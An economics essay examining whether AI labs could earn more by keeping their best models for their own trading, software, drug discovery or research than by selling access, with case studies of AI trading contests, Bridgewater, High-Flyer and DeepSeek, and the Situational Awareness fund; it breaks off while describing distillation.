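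Trading firms report net trading revenue, which is roughly their trading gains before staff and other running costs. Jane Street made a record $39.6 billion in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* cites people familiar with the firm who say it made over $40 billion in the first seven months of 2026, even after losing $15 billion in July. Its rival Citadel Securities made about $9.7 billion in 2024. Nobody publishes an industry total, and many firms are private, but $200 billion a year is a reasonable rough estimate.

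| Firm and period | Yearly rate | Share of $200 billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 34% | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 40% | EconoTimes (unaudited) |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | 20% | The Straits Times (unnamed source) |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $50 billion | 25% | PYMNTS |
| Jane Street, 2025 | $39.6 billion | 20% | VCCircle |
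| Jane Street, January to July 2026 | $69 billion | 34% | IBTimes UK (unnamed sources) |

To replace its sales with trading revenue, Anthropic would therefore need about a third of the industry's total, and OpenAI would need a fifth to a quarter. If the true total is $300 billion, these shares would fall by a third, but Anthropic would still have to become much larger than Jane Street was in 2025.

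Comparing profits instead of revenue changes the answer little. A lab that stopped selling access would no longer need the computers that serve its customers. Anthropic's computing bill was 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If half of that bill was for serving customers, giving up $68 billion of sales would save about $19 billion, leaving $49 billion to replace with trading profit. But trading has costs too. In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street made $10.3 billion of profit on $16.1 billion of trading revenue, a margin of 64 per cent. At that margin, Anthropic would need $77 billion of trading revenue, which is 38 per cent of the industry's total.

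Anthropic may also be unable to save the $19 billion at first. Some of its contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use all of it, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months to September 2027. It might be able to sublet the spare capacity, but it could not postpone the bills after a bad month. Jane Street's loss in July 2026 was nearly as large as Anthropic's revenue for a whole quarter.

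### Trading on what the model reads

Being the only user of a model matters most in trading. Trading also requires few other assets that money can't buy. A lab would need capital, market data, exchange memberships, fast connections and people who can manage risk, and labs have already hired from trading firms. It might have a profitable trading business within a year or two. Earning $1 billion a year would be an excellent start for a new trading firm, but it would equal only about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's sales.

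A language model's most obvious advantage is that it can read quickly. Suppose it reads the quarterly reports of 3,000 American companies as soon as they come out, and predicts better than other traders whether each share will rise or fall. If a forecast is worth an average of 1 per cent, the share typically moves 5 per cent on the day of its report, and trading in that share totals $500 million, the square-root law with the constant *c* set at 1 gives a most profitable order of about $8.9 million and a profit of about $30,000. Over 12,000 reports a year, the total profit is about $356 million.

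A better model would earn much more, because the profit rises with the cube of the forecast's value. A forecast worth 2 per cent would earn $2.8 billion. But if a share's moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the average move is about 4 per cent up or down, so even perfect foresight is worth only about 4 per cent a trade. By the same formula, that would earn about $23 billion a year, a third of what Anthropic earns from selling access. Each order would then be more than a quarter of the day's trading in the share, so the square-root law may no longer hold. A lab could add foreign shares, bonds and longer forecasts, but the $23 billion already assumes that the model is never wrong.

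A lab could also trade in markets too small to pay for a human trader. Suppose it quotes prices in 1,000 obscure securities, each with $20,000 of trading a day, and earns 1 per cent on half of that volume. It would earn $100 a day on each security, or $25 million across all of them over a year of 250 trading days. If the model uses $20 of computing per security per day, the lab would keep $20 million, enough to pay for about four and a half hours of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate.

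Trading uses very little computing power and earns very little compared with sales, so it makes more sense as a sideline than as a replacement for them. But customers may use the same model to trade. A lab could forbid this in its contracts, though the ban would be hard to enforce because a request to summarise a company report looks much the same whether it comes from a trader or a journalist.

### Selling finished software

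The case for a lab using its best model itself looks better in software, where the market is much larger. Businesses and governments spend well over $1 trillion a year on software, so a lab could match Anthropic's sales by winning less than 7 per cent of the market.

Suppose a business app costs $150,000 when human programmers build it, and a lab's model could build the same app with $500 of computing. If the lab sells access for $1,000, it makes $500. If it builds the app itself and charges $100,000, it undercuts every human competitor and makes up to $99,500. On these numbers, a lab whose model could build almost anything would earn far more by using it than by selling access. Keeping the model in-house also makes it harder for rivals to copy and for criminals to misuse.

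The lab can charge a high price only while nobody else has an equally good model. Once customers or competitors have one, they can also build the app for a few hundred dollars, and the price falls towards the cost of the work the model can't do. In Winter's formula, the lab would have an enormous margin but a short lead time.

Much of the $150,000 also pays for work other than writing code, such as finding out what the client wants, moving the old data across, training the staff, and taking responsibility when the app fails. At $100,000 each, a lab would have to deliver 680,000 apps a year to bring in $68 billion. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so each employee would have to look after about 128 new apps a year, or two to three a week.

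The lab could instead sell one product to many customers. That needs less work per customer, but the lab would have to win business from established suppliers. Salesforce, whose software helps companies keep track of their customers, took about 25 years to reach $40 billion in annual revenue. Its clients keep their records in its system and have trained their staff to use it, so a competitor with better code would still have to persuade them to switch. These relationships are the specialised complementary assets that Teece wrote about, and a lab can't build them as fast as it can build the software.

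A lab's own products would probably grow faster than Salesforce did, since Anthropic's revenue went from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to almost $17 billion in a single quarter. But Anthropic was also selling access to its models during that growth.

### Finding drugs

The world spends over $1.5 trillion a year on medicines, so demand wouldn't limit a lab here either, but time would. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from discovery to the pharmacy. A lab would also need chemists, laboratories, hospitals willing to run trials, factories, and people who know how to deal with regulators. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a small drug-discovery company, which gives it some of the expertise but hardly any of the rest.

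Suppose a lab's model finds 50 promising drugs during a one-year lead. Human trials cost an average of $100 million per drug, or $5 billion in total. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market, so five succeed. Each makes $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in the eleventh year. The total is $50 billion, but at a discount rate of 10 per cent it is worth about $12 billion today, or $7 billion after subtracting the cost of the trials. That is a good return, but the money would come too late to pay next year's computing bill. The lab could get some money sooner by selling the drugs to a pharmaceutical company after early trials, for a fee and a share of later sales.

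Unlike a trading forecast, a drug can be patented, and the patent stays valid even if every rival has an equally good model six months later. A lab could therefore turn a short lead in AI into legal monopolies that last for years.

But this is a weak reason to withhold the model from customers. There are thousands of diseases and an enormous number of possible molecules, so other users would often be looking for something else. Two users of the same model might find the same molecule for a popular target, and then the first to apply for a patent would get it. Outside such races, a lab could look for drugs and sell access at the same time, as in the copper example.

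### Speeding up its own research

Labs already use their models to help build the next ones. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this practice central to its business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic also lists the practice as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research" may make its models advance faster than its safety work.

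This is the only use for which a lab already has nearly all the complementary assets, including researchers, computers and the code of its earlier models. It brings in no revenue until the lab sells something, so somebody has to fund it in the meantime. The supply of computing power limits how much the lab can spend on it, but no market does.

By a rough calculation, a lab that delayed releasing its best model would break even only if the delay doubled the speed of its research. Suppose having the best model on the market adds $1.35 billion a month to the lab's sales, which is 20 per cent of Anthropic's run rate. A six-month delay then costs $8.1 billion. If the delay makes research 25 per cent faster, the lab does seven and a half months of work in six and has its next model six weeks sooner, which is worth about $2 billion.

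That condition is hard to meet, because the lab could have used the model for research while selling it. The delay helps only by freeing computers that would otherwise serve customers and by keeping the model from rivals who would use it for their own research. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a head start grows. If each new model speeds up work on the next by more than the one before did, a six-week lead now could become a lead of many months later, and the delay might be worth far more than the lost sales.

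### When the lead is narrow

None of these uses looks able to replace $68 billion a year of sales soon. But a lab can keep its best model for itself and sell its second-best. *S* in the inequality is then only the profit it would lose by offering customers a slightly worse model, rather than the profit on all its sales.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that the answer depends on the size of the lab's lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are level, competition pushes down the price of access, so they should sell products built on their models instead. A lab with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, may do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products that rivals can't yet match, because it will eventually have to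 compete on products anyway and can start while it has an advantage.

Suppose a lab with Anthropic's $81 billion run rate withholds its best model for six months and loses 20 per cent of its sales in that period, or $8.1 billion. To make up for that, its exclusive products would have to win customers who together pay about $2 billion a year for four years. This seems far more achievable than taking a third of the world's trading revenue. The real target is higher, because the lab should count only customers it would not have won if it had also sold the model, and it has to deduct the cost of serving them.

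The loss of sales could also be larger than 20 per cent. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter but by 47 per cent in the third, when, according to thezvi, its models compared less well with those of rivals. Growth of 80 per cent in the third quarter would have brought in nearly $4 billion more. Weaker models can't account for the whole slowdown, because the second quarter's growth rate was bound to fall at some point and seasonal demand may have played a part. But customers of a lab that deliberately sold its second-best model would have the same reason to switch to a rival.

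A narrow lead weakens the case for own use in another way, which Big Technology largely overlooks. Rivals close enough to push down the price of access can also build similar products a few months later. A crowded market therefore reduces *U*₁ as well as *S*, because the lab is the only user for a shorter time. Holding back the best model pays only if the lab can use those months to gain something that lasts, such as customers who find it hard to switch. Selling software can bring in such customers, whereas trading profits end when the lead does.

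### Why landlords rarely run the shops

Shopping centre owners hardly ever run the shops themselves, though they could then keep the shopkeepers' profits as well as the rent. A shoe shop needs someone who knows about shoes, and its profit after rent is usually small. The owner's scarce asset is the location, and the rent already captures most of its value.

Most of a lab's customers resemble these shopkeepers. More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. To replace them with its own businesses, Anthropic would have to learn thousands of trades, many of them slow and not very profitable.

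Customers buy access only if the model is worth more to them than it costs, so a lab that sells access collects only part of that value. Suppose customers pay a fifth of what the model is worth to them. The lab could collect up to five times as much by doing the work itself, but only on the work it can take over. It would have to take over more than a fifth of everything customers do with the model to earn more than it would by selling access. The same reasoning favoured licensing in Winter's example of a firm with a tenth of its industry's output.

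The comparison with landlords fits trading poorly. A second shoe shop may even bring more shoppers to the centre, but a forecast is worth less once a second trader has it. A trading firm can also keep a large share of its revenue as profit, as Jane Street does, while a coffee shop keeps very little. Specialisation is therefore a good reason for a lab to leave most industries, but not trading, to its customers.

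### Lost sales and a stock listing

Big Technology acknowledges that keeping the best models private would probably destroy much of a lab's API revenue just as the lab was preparing to go public. That objection no longer applies in the same form to Anthropic, which has already listed and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It now applies mainly to OpenAI, which has postponed its listing until 2027 and is meanwhile raising private money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

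Shareholders still care about sales after a listing. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or about 18 times its run rate, counting shares it may still have to issue. Investors pay that much because they expect sales to keep growing. They pay much less for trading revenue, which can vanish in a month. Virtu Financial, a listed trading firm, has usually been worth only a few times its yearly revenue. If a lab replaced API revenue with an equal amount of trading revenue, its accounts might look no worse, but its shares would probably fall.

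Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so outside shareholders can't overrule them if they choose to ignore the share price. They would find it harder to ignore the company's suppliers. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure to run it, and expects about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. It could hardly have signed such contracts without the prospect of very large sales.

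### Altman's promise

In a July 2026 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of keeping the best models private. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Big Technology, and he called the concentration of power through AI "a terrifying thing".

Altman may well mean his promise, but a remark in an interview doesn't bind OpenAI, and it also suited the company's business at the time. Like TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers, Altman's is believable as long as keeping it is profitable, which it is while OpenAI depends on selling access. The promise would really be tested if OpenAI could one day earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it.

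The promise also leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. Altman could release a model to everyone and still let his own staff use it several months earlier, or trade with it after its release. Customers would get the access he promised after OpenAI had used the model alone during the period when exclusive use was most profitable.

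## Has anyone yet made money in markets from a private AI edge?

Trading firms have made money with AI for years, but there is no confirmed case of an AI lab earning trading profits from a model it kept to itself. A lab that did so would have good reason to stay quiet, as Renaissance has. Outsiders therefore have to judge from related cases, such as public contests between models and the results of funds that trade with AI or bet on its progress.

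### Models trading on their own

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a competition in which AI models trade without human help. Business Standard describes a run in which eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, traded American technology shares for two weeks. Nof1 gave each model $10,000 for each of four contests with different instructions, or $320,000 in total. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profits.

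If every result had been a fair coin toss, six or fewer wins would happen about once in 3,700 tries. But the models traded similar shares over similar periods, so one bad week for technology shares could have hurt most of them at once.

Some of the losses probably came from trading too much. Grok 4.20 got the best result of all with only 158 trades, in the contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. If each trade cost $1 in commissions and unfavourable prices, Qwen would have spent 14 per cent of its $10,000 on trading, and Grok less than 2 per cent. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says the models also mistime their trades and misjudge how much to bet. He says they "can't really make money by themselves" without a lot of supporting software and data.

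The models also traded differently. Claude mostly bought shares, Gemini readily bet against them, and Qwen borrowed heavily. A model that mostly buys will do well in any two weeks when prices rise, whether or not it can forecast anything.

Other contests have had much the same results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. One profitable model means little, because a contest with eight entrants would almost always have one even if they all picked shares at random.

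Models do better at narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with an AI-driven fund, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches, and asks them which way earnings estimates will move. ChatGPT was right 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the 50.75 per cent that Mercer reportedly claimed for Medallion, because a correct forecast of earnings estimates doesn't guarantee a profitable trade. Other investors may expect the same change, in which case the share price already reflects it.

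Even a model that is usually right about prices can lose money. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave his trading bot about $30 to use on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The bot won about 60 per cent of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost all the money. For example, if a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 when the bet succeeds, a bot that wins 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 10 cents a bet, because it gains 30 cents on six bets out of ten and loses 70 cents on the other four.

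### Why the contests prove little

Two weeks is far too short to tell skill from luck. A model whose edge earned it 50 per cent a year would rank among the best funds in the world, but would gain only about 1.6 per cent in two weeks from that edge. If its portfolio typically moved 3 per cent a day, luck alone would typically move the result by about 9.5 per cent over ten trading days. The model would lose money in about 43 per cent of contests, and Nof1 would need to run about 140 of them back-to-back, which would take more than five years, to be reasonably sure that the edge was real.

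Trading firms usually test a strategy on old prices. That doesn't work well for a language model, because its training data includes what happened next. If someone asks how it would have traded in March 2020, its answer can draw on the fact that share prices crashed. Researchers call this lookahead bias, and to avoid it they have to test the model on future prices, which takes time.

The contests also leave out much of what a professional firm would provide. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. But a firm investing large sums would also have to deal with its own orders moving prices. Trades from a $10,000 account hardly move the share price of a large technology company, so even a winning model would not have shown that its method could work with a billion dollars.

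An unreleased model may also be much better than the ones in the contests. Anyone could buy access to most of those, so any pattern they found was available to thousands of other customers. They are also no longer the newest models, so their results are a poor guide to what the latest ones can do. The contests also test only whether a model can trade alone. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that progress in mathematics means models can plausibly help with quantitative research. A model that is useless at choosing trades could still help a good researcher find a strategy in a week instead of a month.

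The people with the best bots have no reason to enter. Jay Malavia, who co-founded a company that makes software for betting on events, told Bloomberg that if his firm had a trading bot that worked, "I wouldn't give it to you." Nof1 is building a product that lets ordinary traders create their own AI agents, so it gains from publicity that wouldn't help a successful trading firm. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting edge. But he expects that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

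### What Bridgewater's investors knew

Large financial firms already use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but most still want a person to approve trades with real money. A hedge fund that buys access from a lab gets the same model as every other customer, so any private edge must come from what the fund adds to the model, such as its own data, instructions or trading systems.

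Bridgewater, an American hedge fund firm, has gone further than most by running a fund that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. The fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11 per cent in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. That was slightly more than the main funds of Citadel and Millennium made, but much less than the 34 per cent made by Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha II. One year's return is weak evidence about either fund. Pure Alpha II, for example, had averaged less than 3 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024.

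A test that the same part of Bridgewater ran with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, gives a better idea of where an AI edge might come from. It covered six small judgements that Bridgewater's investors make all day, such as whether a news article matters or whether a central bank document hints at the next change in interest rates. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the best commercial models were right only about half the time with simple instructions. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s in percentage terms, but Bridgewater wanted at least 80 per cent before it would trust a model with the work.

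The researchers then took Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Bridgewater's own examples:

1. Outside contractors labelled a large set of documents cheaply, with many mistakes.
2. A first model learned from these labels and then judged the same documents again.
3. Where the model and the contractor disagreed, one of them was probably wrong, so a Bridgewater investor decided.
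4. The researchers used the corrected labels to train the final model.

This model agreed with Bridgewater's investors 84.7 per cent of the time, against 78.2 per cent for the best commercial model, so it made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes by that measure. It also cost nearly 14 times less to run. The two companies ran the test themselves and would like to sell the results. The test didn't measure trading profit, and if the investors' judgement is poor, the model's will be too.

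Still, the test suggests that an AI lab with the best general model would lack some knowledge that trading firms have. Bridgewater's investors could hardly explain why one headline mattered and another didn't, so the labs could not find that knowledge on the internet. A lab could hire experienced investors and teach its model the same way, but it would be starting decades after Bridgewater.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

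High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund manager, is the closest known case of one owner having both a successful trading business and a leading AI lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used AI to predict market trends and in 2021 began buying thousands of Nvidia chips for what was then a side project, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). He launched DeepSeek in 2023. Liang has said that High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work (*DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom*, The Business Times).

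High-Flyer's trading profits paid for DeepSeek's AI, which is the reverse of a lab using its AI to trade. DeepSeek then published its models for anyone to download, while High-Flyer kept its trading methods private.

High-Flyer's recent results have swung widely. *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (李, 2026) gives the figures for all of July, and The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* gives those for the worst week.

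| Period | High-Flyer | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +56.6% on average | +30.5% for the average Chinese quantitative fund | The Business Times |
| Week to 17 July 2026 | −15.7% (one fund) | more than −12% for the index it tries to beat | The Business Times |
| July 2026 | worse than −20% in all nine listed funds | no figure | 李 |
| January to July 2026 | eight of nine funds down, one up 0.04% | no figure | 李 |

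Much of this reflects the Chinese stock market. In 2024 High-Flyer gave up market-neutral funds, which try to cancel out general market moves, and it now mainly runs funds that hold shares and try to beat an index. How far it beats the index is a better measure of its edge. One of its funds beat its benchmark by 24 percentage points a year over almost eight years, until the bad week in July. That is good evidence of a real edge, but DeepSeek's models can't be the main cause, because most of those years came before DeepSeek existed.

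Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's models have helped High-Flyer since then. The jump in its returns in 2025 is weak evidence, because another Chinese firm, Lingjun, gained more than 70 per cent that year, and rivals could also download DeepSeek's published models. High-Flyer might have had an advantage if it could use new models before DeepSeek released them, but its published returns would look much the same either way.

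Money has flowed from the fund to the lab. An investment director in Shanghai estimated that High-Flyer earned more than $700 million (about 5 billion yuan) in fees in 2025. That was plenty for a small lab, but not enough for the one Liang now wants. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. That is roughly ten years of fees at the 2025 rate. Liang put in about 20 billion of it himself, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), and by August DeepSeek was seeking another 50 billion. The first round closed just before High-Flyer's worst month of the year, which was lucky for a lab that had depended on the fund.

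### The Safe Superintelligence rumour

Some people online claim that Safe Superintelligence, the lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, uses its own models to trade in financial markets, but nobody has published evidence for this.

The rumour may have spread because it makes some economic sense. The main cost of keeping a model private is lost sales, and a lab that sells nothing has none to lose. But that is true whether or not the lab is trading. Safe Superintelligence also said at its launch that it would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligent system, so a trading business would break a public promise.

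### Hirshleifer's inventor

A lab could also make money in markets without letting its model trade, by betting on the price changes that its own work will cause. Winter called this the Hirshleifer case, which Jack Hirshleifer set out in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971).

Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794. The machine separated cotton fibre from the seeds much faster than people could by hand. Planters copied it, and Whitney spent years in court for little reward. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have speculated instead, because the gin was bound to affect the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it, the price of enslaved workers, and the prospects of the firms that stored and shipped the crop.

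Suppose Whitney had bought 5,000 acres of suitable land at $2 an acre, and the gin had raised the price to $6. He would have made $20,000 without selling any machines. People copying the gin would have helped him, because the land would have become more valuable as more planters used it. So once he had finished buying land, he would have wanted everyone to hear about the machine. The gin also greatly expanded slavery, and Whitney could have made money from that.

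An AI lab is sometimes in a similar position. IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic indicated that Claude could help replace old business software written in the programming language COBOL, an important source of work for IBM. If a lab bets $1 billion against a share that then falls 10 per cent on the lab's news, it makes $100 million before trading costs. That equals only about half a day of Anthropic's sales, and few announcements move a large company's shares that far.

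A lab knows its own release dates, but not when investors will react. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January. Someone who knew about the release in advance and bought put options on Nvidia that expired on 24 January would have lost money despite being right about the model. There is no public evidence that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs DeepSeek, made such a bet.

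The direction of a price move can be just as hard to predict. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, Anthropic's shares fell after one of its researchers announced that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, tried something close to Hirshleifer's idea on a very large scale. In June 2024 he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that AI would advance quickly and need enormous numbers of chips, power stations and data centres. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on this forecast. The fund was not an AI lab, and the essay had already made its main idea public. Its edge, if it had one, was that Aschenbrenner believed the forecast more firmly than other investors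 did.

For two years this worked extremely well. The fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says the fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and puts its assets at about $20 billion. Other reports say $45 billion, but that figure includes borrowed money and stakes in private companies, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German investment site.

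The fund lost 67 per cent in July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star*. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* reports that some of the memory-chip makers the fund owned fell by 55 to 65 per cent, while software companies it had bet against rose by as much as half. The two sides should have partly offset each other, as Medallion's usually do, but both lost money because they depended on the same belief, that AI would enrich hardware makers and ruin software firms.

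Reports differ on how much the fund had borrowed. Financial Express gives leverage of roughly four times, while Mint, using published excerpts from Aschenbrenner's letter to investors, gives $1.60 of shares owned and $1 of shares sold short for every dollar of capital. Either could explain the loss. On Mint's figures, the fund would lose 67 per cent of its capital if the shares it owned fell 30 per cent and the shares it had sold short rose 19 per cent. With four dollars of shares per dollar of capital, an average move of 17 per cent against the fund would cost it about the same.

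Banks that lend against shares can demand more money when the shares fall, which is known as a margin call. On 30 July Reuters said it was unclear whether the fund had received any, although a source in Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* said its lenders were pressing it. By November the Wall Street Journal was reporting that it had, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel at a discount. The day after the sale, the South Korean share index, which includes some of the same chipmakers, rose nearly 18 per cent.

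Aschenbrenner later told investors that the fall should have been about 50 per cent. If so, investors were left with 33 cents of each dollar instead of 50, and the way he had built the portfolio cost them a third of what they would otherwise have had left. Citadel had cash when the fund needed it. Citadel's own share-trading fund gained 14.2 per cent that month, according to News Anyway, though this may have had little to do with the shares it bought from Aschenbrenner.

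A dollar invested in the fund at the start of 2026 was worth $5.39 by the end of June, about $1.78 by the end of July, and $1.89 by the end of September. A dollar invested at the end of June was worth 35 cents by the end of September.

### How leverage can ruin a correct forecast

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that being right matters less than how an investor sizes a trade, how long he can hold it and how much he borrows. Mathematics, he says, limits how fast a portfolio can grow. The standard formula for that limit is fairly simple. If a portfolio beats the interest rate by an average of *μ* a year, has a yearly volatility of *σ*, and uses leverage *L*, its long-run growth rate above the interest rate is roughly

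*Lμ* − *L*²*σ*²/2

The first term is the gain, which rises in proportion to leverage. The second is the damage from volatility, which rises with the square of leverage. Volatility slows growth because a fund that loses half its money has to double what remains to recover. Growth is fastest at *L* = *μ*/*σ*² and falls to zero at twice that leverage.

Suppose AI shares really will beat the interest rate by 40 per cent a year on average, with a volatility of 50 per cent.

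| Leverage | Typical yearly growth above interest |
|---|---|
| 1 | +32% |
| 1.6 | +38% |
| 3.2 | 0% |
| 4 | −33% |

An investor who knows this and borrows nothing does almost as well as one who borrows the ideal amount. One who uses leverage of four loses a third of his money in a typical year, even though his forecast is exactly right. The formula assumes that the investor keeps adjusting his borrowing and that prices never jump, so in practice leverage becomes dangerous at a lower level. Medallion could borrow far more safely because it made many small bets whose losses mostly came at different times, whereas Aschenbrenner was in effect making a single bet.

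He has since accepted part of this argument. In his November letter, he blames the way the fund was built rather than his view of AI, and says that being too early amounts to being wrong. The fund has paid off its loans and closed its bets against shares, so a margin call can't force it to sell again.

Timing was still hard for the fund even though it avoided debt. At the end of September it held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. The shares fell 58 per cent in October and another 11 per cent in the first part of November, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*. Then Aschenbrenner's letter recommending the company began to circulate, and the shares rose by more than 50 per cent. In Hirshleifer's argument, the speculator's last step is likewise to publish what he knows after he has bought. If the fund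 still held the shares, it would have recovered some of its loss, but the price would still have been about 40 per cent lower than at the end of September.

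## Could an AI lab keep its lead secret, and pay for it?

Renaissance could keep Medallion private for three decades because rivals were slow to catch up, the fund's profits covered its costs, and outsiders saw very little of what it did. Frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models, have shorter leads, much higher costs, and far more people watching them.

### How long a lead lasts

A lab loses its edge once anyone can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or 7 points.

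In some fields the gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and about seven months for following furniture assembly in photographs. Leads also used to last longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, matched it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

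These gaps are measured by taking a new open model and finding the first closed model that was equally good, so they don't show how long open models will need to match today's best closed model. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know when an open model would reach that score.

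The gaps are also measured from one public release to another, so if a lab uses a model in-house for two months before releasing it, its actual lead is two months longer.

Leads over other closed labs have been much shorter. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long it took another lab to match each leading model.

| Leading model | Score | First match from another lab | Score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
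| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 153.7 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.3 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 14 days |

Epoch's scores are too rough to rank models this close together. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 runs from 151 to 161, which covers every score in the table, so perhaps no lab had a real lead. An overall index could also miss a large advantage in one profitable task, such as forecasting prices.

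### What a short lead costs

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, and the lab has to earn that back from its own use of the model before rivals catch up. If the lead lasts *m* months, the lab needs to earn profit at a yearly rate of $10 billion × 12/*m*. The last column assumes the lab earns nothing for the first two months while it sets up the business.

| Lead | Yearly profit needed | With two months of setting up |
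|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 12 months | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| 36 months | $3.3 billion | $3.5 billion |

With a three-year lead, the lab would need to earn less a year than Medallion made in an ordinary year of the 2010s. With a four-month lead, it would need to earn more than the $23 billion a year that a trader with perfect foresight about company reports would make in the earlier example. The two months of setup double the annual target for a four-month lead but barely change it for a three-year lead.

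The figures scale with the training cost, so a $1 billion model would need a tenth as much. They are slightly too strict, because a lab's profits from using its own model would shrink when rivals caught up but wouldn't disappear all at once.

A lab can stay ahead for much longer than four months by releasing one better model after another. Renaissance similarly had to keep finding new signals as old ones faded, but it did so with about 300 people and some computers. The lab would have to pay for another training run for each new model.

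### What private use would protect

Selling API access lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It works roughly like this:

1. The rival collects a large set of questions that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty software.
2. It sends them to the better model through the API and stores the answers.
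3. It trains its own model until that model gives similar answers to the same questions.

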